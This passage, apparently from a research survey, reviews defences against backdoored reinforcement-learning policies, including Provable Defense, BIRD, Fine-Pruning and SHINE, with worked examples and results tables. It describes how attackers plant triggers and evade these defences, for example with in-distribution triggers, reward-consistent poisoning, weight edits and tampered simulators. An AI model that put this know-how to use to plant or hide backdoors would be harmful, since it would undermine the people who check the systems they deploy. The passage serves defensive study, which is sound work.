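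The clean win rates that Yu and colleagues list for STRIP, 87.1% and 79.3%, appear to be rescaled copies of these and add no new evidence.

### Provable Defense: keeping only the familiar directions

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the user cannot retrain the policy but can watch it act for a while in a clean environment. The method relies on ordinary observations using only some of the possible combinations of pixel values. If a corner of the Breakout screen is always black, a filter can black out that corner without hurting the policy's performance, and doing so removes any white trigger patch placed there.

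The defender first records n clean observations, each written as a vector s of D numbers. If the numbers are measured from their averages, the covariance matrix is

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ,

which shows how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of observations, and the eigenvalue of each is the amount of variation along it. The defender keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U. The space they span is the safe subspace E. From then on, the policy receives

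s′ = UUᵀs

in place of s. This is the point in E closest to the real observation.

The method discards directions in the input instead of pruning neurons, as one of the repairs in Neural Cleanse does. The backdoor remains in the network, so the defence works only while the filter stays in place.

A small example has three numbers per observation: the ball's horizontal position, the paddle's horizontal position (both measured from the centre of the screen) and the brightness of a corner pixel. The policy is good at the game, so the paddle tends to follow the ball. The defender records four clean observations, (2, 1, 0), (−2, −1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (−1, −2, 0), whose covariance matrix is

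| | Ball | Paddle | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Paddle | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue is 4.5, for the direction (1, 1, 0), in which ball and paddle move together. The next is 0.5, for (1, −1, 0), which represents the gap between them. The last is 0, for the corner pixel. If the attacker lights up the corner, the policy sees (2, 1, 5) without the defense. A defender who keeps only the first two directions turns this back into (2, 1, 0), which is what the policy would have seen without the trigger.

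### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem says that the filtered policy, with the trigger present, earns an expected return within ε of the optimum, provided the number of clean interactions is at least of the order

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²).

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the subspace idea to control programs for mobile networks, sets out the conditions for such a guarantee. The backdoored policy must match a good policy on clean states. A small change to the observation must cause only a limited change in the policy's output, and the average size of a triggered observation must have an upper limit. Most importantly, the trigger must lie entirely in E⊥, the set of directions perpendicular to the safe subspace. In the example, only the corner pixel meets this condition.

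Rearranged, the bound limits the loss to a multiple of √(D/n) / (1 − γ)². It grows with D because more pixels mean more directions to estimate. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count towards the return. It plausibly appears twice because the policy can err at any of those steps and each error can worsen the steps after it.

The guarantee requires a very large number of clean interactions for Atari. A standard observation consists of four stacked 84×84 greyscale frames, or 28,224 numbers. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the discounted return cannot exceed 100. To keep the loss within 10, a tenth of that maximum, the formula gives about 28 billion clean interactions, ignoring the constant factor that the notation hides. Experiments on Breakout have used about 33,000, so any success there is an empirical finding that the theorem does not cover.

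Simple tasks need fewer observations. *ORAN-DEFEND* uses 2,048 clean states by default and still recovered 100% of the performance with only eight. Eight observations span at most eight directions, so the control programs in that test must have depended on very few features of their input. The threat model also assumes the trigger lies in E⊥, so the test measures how well the defender can estimate the subspace, not whether real attackers would stay outside it.

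### Results in Atari games

Bharti and colleagues found that the defence performed well in two Atari environments, Breakout and a version of Boxing in which the policy reads the console's memory instead of the screen. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Chen and colleagues ran it on four games against TrojDRL's untargeted attack:

| Game | Clean return, before → after | Poisoned return, before → after |
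|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 142 | 8.0 → 140 |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 238 | 19 → 325 |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 4,941 | 150 → 6,180 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 932 | 146 → 853 |

The filter reduced the policies' clean return by between 46% and 63%. But the clean and poisoned "after" scores for each game are fairly close, and the poisoned score is higher in Space Invaders and Qbert, so the trigger had little effect once the filter was in place. The scores stayed low because the filter damaged the rest of the picture, which affected clean and poisoned play alike.

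Yuan and colleagues reported a much worse result. One backdoored Breakout policy scored 2.5 with Provable Defense and 28.63 with SHINE. Both tests limited each game to 2,000 steps, so the limit does not explain the gap. With the trigger appearing and no defence, the policy scored 16.40, so the filter's recovery rate was about −2.3.

That result probably reflects the settings more than the method. Yuan and colleagues tried several cut-offs for which directions to keep and reported the best. A cut-off that kept every direction would have left the observation unchanged and scored about 16.40, so none of the filters they tried can have come close to keeping every direction. One possible reason is that they had too few clean observations, since n observations span at most n directions.

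Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison shows the same pattern as Chen and colleagues' table. The Breakout score falls from 445.3 to 212.2 in clean play and rises from 33.1 to 220.7 in poisoned play. The clean scores are the rescaled 2023 scores, and the poisoned scores probably are too, since the two papers' recovery rates match to two decimal places in all three games they share. The independent evidence against the method is therefore one set of four games and one poorly explained Breakout score.

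### Why the filter harms clean play

Chen and colleagues suspect that the loss arises because the method projects every observation, including clean ones, and sometimes projects them wrongly. In the three-number example, suppose the defender keeps only the direction with the largest eigenvalue, which accounts for 90% of the variation. The clean observation (2, 1, 0) then becomes (1.5, 1.5, 0). The ball was one unit to the right of the paddle, but the projected observation places it directly above the paddle, so the policy keeps the paddle still and misses the ball.

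The filter keeps the directions in which observations vary most, which may not be the ones that matter for choosing an action. In this example, it discarded the gap between ball and paddle, which is small because the policy plays well. On a real Breakout screen, the ball covers only a few pixels and is in a different place in almost every frame. Its movements are probably spread over many directions with small eigenvalues, so a filter that keeps too few directions would blur the ball before affecting the bricks.

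Errors can also build on each other. A policy acting on distorted observations makes mistakes that lead to states it would not normally reach. The clean recordings contain few such states, so the filter distorts observations of them even more.

At least one setting seems to avoid the loss in Breakout. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) reports results for different numbers of directions, using 32,768 clean samples. With 20,000 directions, the policy kept its original performance and was no longer affected by the simple white patch in the corner. A defender can look for such a setting before deployment, because measuring the clean return does not require the trigger. However, each extra direction also gives a trigger another way through the projection.

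### The cost of decomposing and projecting

The covariance matrix for a standard Atari observation has 28,224 rows and columns, or nearly 800 million entries. The computation needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of D, the number of values in the observation. Doubling the width and height of the screen multiplies D by four, so this step takes 64 times as much computation. Vyas and colleagues found that the method took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

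Yu and colleagues measured much shorter times on an RTX 5090 graphics card. Building the subspace from ten episodes took 0.93 hours, and running 1,000 episodes took 1.29 hours with the filter, compared with less than 14 minutes without it. Ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps yield at most 20,000 observations, so the subspace omits at least 8,224 of the 28,224 directions, even if the policy needs some of them.

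The slowdown during play matters more than the setup time because it recurs at every step. Projecting an observation with the full matrix takes about 800 million multiplications per step, while the kind of small convolutional network usually used for Atari needs fewer than 10 million. SHINE took 6.75 hours in the same comparison, nearly all of it before deployment. At these speeds, Provable Defense would have used more computing time than SHINE after roughly 5,500 episodes.

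### Triggers made from ordinary parts of the game

The corner patch is an easy target for the filter. Vyas and colleagues instead trained a Breakout policy with an in-distribution trigger, meaning one that resembles an ordinary observation. They used a single missing tile in the wall of bricks. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, but the rules of the game make this particular arrangement practically impossible unless the attacker inserts it.

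Provable Defense failed against this trigger. The policy's score did not improve as the number of clean samples grew, and changing the number of directions made little difference. With more than 25,000 directions, the score improved slightly, but it did not really recover at any number up to 28,000, the largest tested.

The filter fails because bricks disappear in every normal game, so the directions that describe missing bricks have large eigenvalues and belong to the safe subspace. The subspace also contains every weighted sum of the observations that produced it, including combinations that never occur. In the three-number example, (2, −2, 0) puts the ball far to the right and the paddle far to the left. A good policy never reaches that position, but the filter leaves it unchanged. An attacker could use it as a trigger, and more clean observations would not help, because the filter checks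 directions and not how often a combination occurs.

STRIP can detect a trigger that looks ordinary, as long as the trigger dominates the policy's output. Yuan and colleagues describe the triggers in their StarCraft tests as in-distribution, and STRIP still raised the QMIX team's poisoned win rate from 19.6% to 85.3%. A trigger that consists of a missing tile may be harder to detect, because superimposing a screen that has the tile partly fills the gap. This could erase the trigger and let the observation pass as clean.

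Vyas and colleagues suggest monitoring the policy's neurons instead. They trained an agent to cross a grid with a river of lava and planted a backdoor that makes it walk into the lava when extra lava squares form a cross with the river. Classifiers trained only on neuron activity from clean episodes detected up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of clean ones. Like STRIP, this only detects the trigger, so the agent still needs a safe action to fall back on, and in this grid the alarm has to come before the agent steps into the lava.

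### Replacing the observation with a prediction

A missing tile looks normal in a single frame, but the game's rules don't allow a tile to vanish without the ball touching it. A defence that models how the game moves from one state to the next could detect this. It could also supply a clean observation for the policy to act on, which STRIP does not.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), who are not the group behind BIRD, built a defence of this kind in *Recover Triggered States*. They run the backdoored policy in a clean environment and train a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. During deployment, the defender compares each incoming state with the prediction. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the policy acts on the predicted state instead.

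A prediction can be close to the real state and still lead the policy to a different action. The training objective therefore has two parts:

minimise over T:  ‖sₜ − T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)‖ + ‖aₜ − π(T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))‖.

The first part penalises errors in the predicted state. The second penalises predictions that would make the policy π act differently from how it acted on the real state.

The tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with two versions of the policy saved after 500,000 and 800,000 training steps. The dynamics model learned from 50,000 recorded steps. The trigger appeared for either one or two consecutive steps in every twenty:

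| | Policy at 500,000 steps | Policy at 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,523 | 2,994 |
| One-step trigger, no defence | 1,247 | 998 |
| One-step trigger, state error only | 1,526 | 2,214 |
| One-step trigger, both errors | 1,516 | 3,113 |
| Two-step trigger, no defence | 112 | 64 |
| Two-step trigger, state error only | 113 | 679 |
| Two-step trigger, both errors | 1,341 | 3,085 |

Adding the action error made the predicted states less accurate but the actions more accurate. For the earlier policy, the average state error rose from 0.17 to 0.31, while the average action error fell from 0.35 to 0.08. Provable Defense has no such term and chooses its directions by how much the observations vary, without checking how the policy uses them.

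The two-step results also show the method's main weakness, which is that errors accumulate when the trigger lasts for a second step, because the model then has to predict from its own previous prediction. In the tests of BIRD the trigger is present at every step, which would leave the policy acting on predictions for an entire episode. The defence also cannot undo an opponent-action trigger, because the opponent really has stood still and there is no hidden clean state to restore. The 2026 comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Guo and Huang do not include this method, so the evidence for it is limited to two policies for one simulated robot.

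## BIRD: restoring the trigger from the value function and resetting neurons

BIRD (Backdoor Identification and Removal for deep reinforcement learning) tries to remove the backdoor from the network, unlike STRIP and Provable Defense. It reconstructs a trigger with the value network, uses that trigger to decide whether the policy has a backdoor, and then resets a few neurons and retrains the policy. Chen and colleagues tested it in ten environments that cover single agents, cooperative teams and two-player games.

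### How poisoned rewards give the trigger away

In attacks such as TrojDRL, the attacker occasionally shows the trigger during training and gives the agent a very high reward for taking the chosen action. The policy learns to take that action, and the value network, trained on the same rewards, learns to assign very high values to triggered states, even though the action loses points in the real game. These inflated estimates remain after training ends and the attacker's rewards stop.

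Suppose a Breakout value network estimates that an ordinary screen is worth 4 points. With the trigger patch added, it might estimate 30, even though the agent is about to miss the ball. A defender who tries many small changes to the screen and keeps the ones that raise the estimate most should end up with something like the patch.

BIRD's search follows this idea:

maximise over Δ:  Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a|s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a).

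Here Δ is the change to the observation, ρ(s) is how often the policy visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the value network's estimate of the return after taking action a in s. The sum is the average value that the network assigns to the policy's own choices while Δ is present. Neural Cleanse has to run a separate search for each target action. This objective contains no target, so it also suits untargeted attacks and the continuous joint movements of the MuJoCo bodies.

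### Steering the search towards a patch

Maximising the value alone tends to produce noise spread across the screen. Chen and colleagues assume that attackers prefer small, solid triggers, so they add two penalties:

size:  Σ |Δᵢⱼ|

roughness:  Σ (Δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Δᵢⱼ)² + Σ (Δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Δᵢⱼ)².

Changing nine pixels by 1 gives a size penalty of 9 wherever the pixels are. If they form a 3×3 block in the middle of the screen, only the 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels along its border differ, and the roughness penalty is 12. If no two of the nine pixels touch, each one differs from all four of its neighbours and the roughness penalty is 36, so the search favours the block.

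The published formula adds both penalties to a quantity that the search maximises, so their weights must be negative. With positive weights, the search would favour large, scattered changes.

BIRD also draws its candidate triggers at random instead of adjusting a single one. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change must lie between −1 and 1. For each pixel, BIRD draws a number p from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, and sets Δ = 2p − 1. It fixes the first parameter at α and writes the second as α + e, which leaves one number per pixel to learn. The mean of p is α/(2α + e), so the average change is

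Δ = 2α/(2α + e) − 1 = −e/(2α + e).

With α = 2, on average, a pixel with e = 0 stays the same, one with e = −1.5 gets brighter by 0.6, and one with e = 6 gets darker by 0.6. The final trigger uses these averages, which are less noisy than any single draw. A small network computes e from the current state, so the trigger can in principle move or change shape during a game.

BIRD improves the draws with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. It draws several changes, scores each one with the value network, and makes the high-scoring changes more likely in the next round. BIRD never passes gradients through the value network, so it does not compute how the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Chen and colleagues did this to avoid adversarial examples, which here are faint patterns that inflate the value estimate without affecting what the policy does.

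This gives only partial protection. Any change that raises the estimate improves the objective, whether or not the action changes. On average, REINFORCE moves in the same direction as a method that uses those gradients, but its steps are much noisier, which probably makes a finely tuned pattern over thousands of pixels hard to find. The detection step is a second safeguard because it measures the points the agent actually scores.

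### Measuring the damage a trigger does

To decide whether a policy is backdoored, BIRD plays a number of episodes normally and then the same number with the restored trigger added at every step. It computes

φ = (return with trigger − return without trigger) / η_max,

where η_max is the largest difference in reward that the environment allows. A policy counts as backdoored if φ is −0.9 or lower.

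Chen and colleagues' Breakout policies averaged 298 points without the true trigger and 8.0 with it. If BIRD restored that trigger perfectly and η_max were 298, φ would be (8.0 − 298)/298 = −0.97, and the defender would flag the policy. If BIRD were run on a clean policy and the change it restored raised the score from 300 to 305, φ would be about +0.02 and the policy would pass.

The choice of η_max matters a great deal. If η_max is the unrepaired policy's own clean score, the true trigger gives a φ between −0.91 and −0.99 in the four Atari games and the two StarCraft tests, just past the threshold. In the two-player games, φ is only −0.69 in You Shall Not Pass, −0.61 in Sumo and −0.55 in Run to Goal, so even a perfect copy of the attacker's trigger would leave those policies unflagged.

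BIRD flagged some policies in these games, so either η_max was smaller there or the restored change did more harm than the real trigger. The second explanation is plausible because BIRD applies its change at every step, while the opponent stands still for only a few steps. But a change that disruptive could also make a clean policy lose.

### What the detection scores reveal

Detecting backdoors by lost reward gave much higher F1 scores than detecting them by trigger size, 0.909 against 0.571 in Qbert and 1.000 against 0.347 on the COMA teams. Each test had only ten policies, so few combinations of errors are possible, and the errors can be worked out from the scores.

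BIRD's score of 0.909 on Qbert means that it caught all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean policy. It made no mistakes on the COMA teams. Its score of 0.667 in You Shall Not Pass could mean that it caught five backdoored policies with five false alarms, four with three, or three with one. A defender would get the first of these results by flagging every policy.

The scores for trigger size are oddly low, at 0.347 on COMA and 0.263 in You Shall Not Pass. Sorting ten policies once cannot produce either value, so they may be averages over several runs or thresholds.

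The false alarm in Qbert matters because Chen and colleagues expected the test not to flag clean policies. They argue that a change which raises a clean policy's value estimate will either help the agent play better or have little effect. However, the value network bases its estimate on the observation, which may not match what is happening in the game. In Breakout, for example, a second ball painted into the image could raise the estimate while drawing the paddle away from the real ball.

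BIRD's verdict on the same policy can also vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues tested several triggers in Space Invaders, each with five new backdoored policies and the same five clean ones. With the default 3×3 trigger, BIRD made no mistakes. With a 5×5 trigger its F1 score was 0.833, which is possible only if it caught all five backdoored policies and flagged two clean ones. Those two had passed the first test, and because BIRD judges each policy separately, the new backdoored policies can't explain the change. The search relies on random draws, so it is worth repeating before rejecting a policy.

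### Resetting the neurons that the trigger excites

Chen and colleagues first tried to repair the policy by adding BIRD's restored trigger to the game and retraining with unpoisoned rewards. The policy learned to cope with the restored trigger but remained vulnerable to the true one unless the two were very similar. Varying the restored trigger with random noise during training did not solve the problem, and the policy often became worse at the clean game.

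Earlier work on classifiers suggests that a backdoor creates a shortcut, a small group of neurons that carries the signal from the trigger to the attacker's output. A restored trigger might therefore excite many of the same neurons as the true trigger even if the two look different. Chen and colleagues compared the neurons most active under each trigger and found a large overlap.

BIRD adds the restored trigger to the policy's input and zeroes the weights of the 10 to 30 most active neurons. The defender chooses the number for each policy by watching the first few rounds of retraining. BIRD then retrains the whole network with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient algorithm, in an environment where the restored trigger appears periodically. Retraining all the weights gives the policy enough capacity to learn to play with the trigger on screen.

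The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because BIRD ranks neurons by their activity under the trigger without subtracting their usual activity. A neuron that responds strongly to the paddle in every frame would appear near the top of both lists, even if it had nothing to do with the backdoor. A comparison with the most active neurons on clean screens would show how much of the overlap comes from the shortcut.

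To protect the policy's clean performance, BIRD limits how far retraining can move it:

maximise the return with the restored trigger present, subject to KL(π_new(·|s) ‖ π_old(·|s)) ≤ ε₁ on clean states.

The old policy is the backdoored one, which played well when no trigger was present. Chen and colleagues justify the limit with an inequality stating that the two policies' returns differ by at most a constant C times the largest KL divergence. That inequality cannot hold in general. Take a one-step game in which the left action earns 1 point, the right action earns nothing, and the old policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Raising the probability of left to 0.51 changes the expected return by 0.01 and gives a KL divergence of about 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. Raising it to 0.501 instead requires a C of at least 500, and smaller changes require larger values still.

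A valid bound uses the square root of the KL divergence, so a defender has to divide ε₁ by four to halve the guaranteed maximum loss. The limit still keeps the policies close, but less strictly than the formula suggests.

### Fine-pruning starts from clean data

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), an older defence, chooses neurons in nearly the opposite way. It removes those that stay dormant on clean inputs, on the theory that a backdoor relies on capacity the network does not otherwise use. The defender runs the classifier on clean examples and records each neuron's average activity. The defender then removes neurons from the last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean examples falls too far.

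The defender first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. Next, the defender removes neurons that respond mainly to the trigger, and the backdoor weakens. After that, accuracy drops because the defender is removing neurons that the classifier needs for clean inputs. Liu and colleagues stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. By then, the attack's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

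The BIRD paper also presents an attack that makes normal and backdoor behaviour share the same neurons, so pruning alone no longer removes the backdoor. The full method therefore follows pruning with fine-tuning on clean data.

Fine-pruning needs no trigger, so a poor reconstruction cannot affect it. However, it disabled the backdoors in these three networks only after removing 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. BIRD resets 10 to 30 neurons, and these can include neurons that are also active in ordinary play, which may help against an attacker who merges the backdoor behaviour with ordinary behaviour. If the reconstructed trigger is badly wrong, though, BIRD may reset neurons unrelated to the backdoor.

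Pruning carries an extra risk in a policy because some neurons may matter only in rare situations, such as when a single brick is left in Breakout. Their average activity would be low, so they would be among the first removed, and a short test in the clean environment might never reach a state that needs them. Chen and colleagues leave combining pruning with BIRD to future work.

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a backdoor for AI agents that an attacker plants in dormant neurons by editing the weights of a finished model. The paper acknowledges that these neurons are candidates for fine-pruning, but does not show whether any particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

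### Results in the three settings

Chen and colleagues repaired five backdoored policies for each task and tested them over 1,000 games.

| Task | Clean score, before → after | Poisoned score, before → after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 320 | 8.0 → 269 | 0.90 |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 529 | 19 → 543 | 0.89 |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 13,389 | 150 → 12,694 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 1,741 | 146 → 1,686 | 0.98 |
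| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% → 70.2% | 6.5% → 70.9% | 0.95 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% → 89.2% | 1.3% → 90.7% | 0.97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% → 48.2% | 16.5% → 46.7% | 0.83 |
| Sumo (humans) | 28.9% → 27.2% | 11.2% → 25.1% | 0.79 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% → 44.2% | 22.5% → 43.1% | 0.76 |

BIRD restored most of the lost performance in all three types of game and worked best when the trigger was a patch. Its average recovery rate was 0.93 in the Atari games, 0.96 in the team games and 0.79 in the two-player games. Clean fine-tuning, the only other retraining method in the main comparison, barely improved the poisoned policies' scores.

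The repair modestly reduced performance in clean play. The win rate fell by between 1.7 and 5.5 percentage points in all five team and two-player tests, and the Space Invaders score fell by 13%. All the win-rate drops except the one in Sumo are larger than the standard deviation between the unrepaired policies, so the loss is probably real. The KL limit reduces this kind of damage but does not prevent it.

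Chen and colleagues also used Space Invaders to test BIRD against a circle, a triangle, squares of 5×5 and 7×7 pixels, and two higher rates of poisoning during training. After the repair, the poisoned score was at least 501 in every case except the highest poisoning rate, where it was 428. BIRD can therefore handle some variety in solid patches.

The scores that Yu and colleagues listed for BIRD in 2026 add little, because they appear to be rescaled from the same results. Even the poisoned scores give recovery rates that match the table above, to within rounding, in all eight tasks the two papers share.

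*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) provides better support. Vyas, Caron and colleagues tested BIRD against TrojDRL and reported average scores of 275 in Breakout and 548 in Space Invaders, close to the original 269 and 543. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the repaired policy averaged 20.0.

On Yu and colleagues' hardware, BIRD took 12 minutes to restore a trigger and 1.13 hours to retrain the policy. SHINE took 6.75 hours for the same two steps.

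### How much of the repair comes from the reset

To measure what the reset contributes, Chen and colleagues retrained the same policies without it, using the same restored triggers and the same KL limit:

| Task | Unrepaired, poisoned | Retrained without reset | Retrained with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, COMA | 1.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5% | 29.5% | 46.7% |

Without the reset, the recovery rate fell from 0.97 to 0.06 for COMA and from 0.83 to 0.36 for You Shall Not Pass. The paper reports the Qbert result as 0.0%, although the game is scored in points. If this means a score of zero, retraining without the reset made the policy worse than the unrepaired one, which scored 150. The entry could also be a misprint, so the other two tasks are safer evidence.

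The triggers BIRD restored for the COMA teams did enough damage for perfect detection, but retraining against them barely protected the teams from the real trigger. A restored trigger can therefore be accurate enough for detection and still be of little use for retraining.

Chen and colleagues say that BIRD's restored triggers match the true ones more closely than those of Neural Cleanse and Pixel, a newer trigger-reconstruction method for image classifiers. But the main paper gives no fidelity scores and lists better fidelity as future work. The weak results without the neuron reset suggest that the match was often poor.

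Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with resetting randomly chosen neurons, or with resetting the same neurons and then retraining without a trigger. The reset may work by breaking the shortcut, as they believe, but it may also help simply by disrupting the policy enough for retraining to change it. If so, finding the right neurons would matter less, and so would the trigger used to find them.

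### When the seller keeps the value network

BIRD relies on the value network, which a seller does not have to include. A defender could train a new one in the clean environment, but the trigger would not appear there, so nothing in that training would lead the network to assign it a high value.

This problem is more serious for some training algorithms than for others. QMIX agents choose their actions from value estimates, so the seller has to supply the networks that produce them for the agents to work. A COMA team uses its central critic only during training, so the seller can withhold or replace it without affecting how the team plays.

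### When the trigger moves or consists of an opponent's actions

Chen and colleagues assume one backdoor per policy. The roughness penalty also pushes the search towards solid patches, and so away from triggers made of scattered pixels.

The BIRD paper tested a trigger that changed its shape and position from state to state, but the attack itself did not work well. It lowered the Space Invaders score only from 580 to 510 in the untargeted version and to 445 in the targeted one. The experiment was therefore not a real test of BIRD's ability to adapt the trigger to each state. Yu and colleagues later tested BIRD on a patch that moves around the corners of the screen and measured a recovery rate of 0.74.

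In another adaptive test, the attacker knew about the neuron reset and trained the policy so that no neuron became unusually active. BIRD still raised the poisoned score from 170 to 512, while the clean score fell from 582 to 563. The recovery rate was 0.83, slightly below the 0.89 in the standard test. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one game and one way of evading the reset.

BIRD is less suited to opponent-action triggers. It represents the opponent's behaviour as a separate change to the victim's observation at each step. As with Neural Cleanse, the search can settle on changes that no real opponent could produce. This may be why detection and recovery were both weakest in the two-player games.

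### When the backdoor leaves no mark on the value function

BIRD depends most on the attacker's rewards being large enough to stand out, and newer attacks avoid such rewards. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier attacks used rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in Qbert, where training rewards normally lie between 0 and 1. A simple range check would catch these rewards. Rathbun et al.'s own attack keeps every reward within the normal range.

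Their analysis also shows how faint the trace in the value function can become. If U and L are the highest and lowest normal rewards, the trigger can raise the value of a state by at most

(U − L)/γ

above what the best action would be worth without the trigger. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is about 1.01. One extra reward in the near future would raise the estimate by nearly as much, so BIRD's search could easily settle on something other than the trigger. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato say that they demonstrate BIRD's shortcomings, but the only defence they test is Provable Defense. Yu and colleagues did run BIRD against an attack of this type, and its recovery rate was 0.64.

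An attacker may not need to tamper with the rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors through a tampered simulator, without reading or changing the rewards. In their model, an agent that obeys the trigger does as well during training as it would have done without the trigger. Nothing in this training would push a value network to rate triggered states more highly, so BIRD's objective would not guide the search for the trigger. They did not test BIRD. BIRD's other main requirement is a clean environment for retraining, and a defender who used the same simulator for this would expose the policy to the attack again.

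Other attackers are likely to aim for consistency with the value function, since *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already treats it as a design goal.

The clearest failure in a direct test comes from a backdoor that Vyas, Caron and colleagues wrote into the policy's weights after training had finished. The value network had learned only from honest rewards. BIRD's average scores were:

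| Game | Against TrojDRL | Against edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 263.5 |

This backdoor runs through only one neuron per layer, so resetting the right neurons should have disabled it. The search for the trigger probably failed, because there were no inflated values for it to find.

Fine-pruning might do better here. Vyas, Caron and colleagues prove that, when no trigger is present, the backdoored policy earns the same return as a copy with the backdoor's neurons removed. A defender could therefore prune those neurons without reducing the return in clean play, and the neurons should be easy to find because they are inactive on clean observations. The paper does not test this, but it recommends neuron activity as a more promising signal than the observation.

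## SHINE: finding the trigger in failed episodes and retraining against it

To use SHINE, a defender needs the policy's weights and recordings from the operating environment, where the trigger has already made the agent fail. SHINE doesn't need the seller's value network or a clean environment, which are BIRD's two main requirements. Yuan and colleagues reason that if a trigger caused the failures, explaining them should reveal the trigger.

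SHINE searches for the trigger in two stages. It first identifies the time steps that best explain a bad result, then finds the observation features that determined the agent's action at those steps. After that, it retrains the policy in the operating environment, using the reconstructed trigger to tell triggered states from clean ones.

### Finding the steps that decide an episode

The first stage of SHINE comes from *EDGE*, an explanation method that Guo, Wu and colleagues published in 2021. *EDGE* aims to identify which moments of a game decide its result, using only the recorded states, actions and rewards. It trains a model to predict the final result from the whole episode, and the model's last layer gives every time step a weight.

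A recurrent network reads the episode and summarises the game up to each step t as a list of numbers hₜ. A small second network turns the last of these into a summary e of the whole episode. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar outputs for similar inputs, then gives each step a value fₜ. EDGE adds two such processes together, one that compares single steps and one that compares whole episodes, so a step in one game of Pong can inform the model about a similar step in another. The predicted return is a weighted sum,

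y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise,

and games that end in a win or a loss use a classifier of the same form.

EDGE's basic version uses the same weights for every episode, so it treats step 40 as equally important in every game. But a trigger can appear at a different moment in each game, so SHINE uses another small network to compute each weight from hₜ and e, an option that Guo and colleagues also describe. SHINE then keeps the steps with the largest weights in each failed episode.

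An exact Gaussian process would compare every step with every other, which for 200 episodes of 2,000 steps requires a table of 160 billion entries. EDGE instead compares each step with a much smaller set of representative points, whose positions it learns during training.

The steps that best predict a failure may not contain the trigger. In Pong, the ball passing the paddle perfectly predicts a lost point, but the trigger may have disappeared by then. Guo and Huang adapted SHINE to score individual steps and measured how well the scores separate triggered steps from clean ones. The average AUROC was 0.819 in three Atari games and 0.796 in four two-player games.

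An AUROC of 0.819 is modest, but SHINE uses only the top-scoring steps. If the trigger appears in 10% of steps, and the scores of clean and triggered steps follow normal distributions with equal variance, about 73% of the top-scoring 1% of steps would contain the trigger. The second stage would then start from mostly triggered steps instead of the mostly clean steps in a random sample.

### Finding the features that fix the action

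The second stage looks for the smallest part of the observation that is enough to make the policy repeat its recorded action. It uses a mask m with one entry for each feature. An entry of 1 keeps the feature and an entry of 0 sets it to zero. SHINE learns the probability θⱼ that it keeps feature j:

maximise over θ:  E[ log π(a | s⊙m) ] − λR(θ).

Here s and a are the state and action recorded at a selected step, and the average is over the selected steps and random draws of the mask. The penalty R, called an elastic net, combines the sizes of the probabilities with their squares, so keeping more features increases it. For continuous actions, the first term measures how close the policy's action on the masked state is to the recorded one.

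The earlier three-number version of Breakout shows how this isolates a trigger. Suppose the policy observes (2, 1, 5), with the ball to the right of the paddle and the corner pixel lit, and moves left. With a penalty of 0.1 for each feature kept, four of the possible masks would score as follows, using invented probabilities:

| Features kept | Probability of left | Log-probability | After the penalty |
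|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, paddle and corner | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.34 |
| Ball and paddle | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.50 |
| Corner | 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| None | 0.33 | −1.11 | −1.11 |

The corner alone wins, because it explains the bad move almost as well as the full observation does.

A real screen has far too many features to try every mask, and a mask made only of zeros and ones gives gradient descent nothing to follow. SHINE therefore uses a smooth approximation,

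mⱼ ≈ σ( [ log(θⱼ/(1−θⱼ)) + log(uⱼ/(1−uⱼ)) ] / τ ),

where uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a temperature. At a low temperature mⱼ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it is close to 1 with probability θⱼ. Small changes in θⱼ now change the mask gradually, so the search can improve it step by step.

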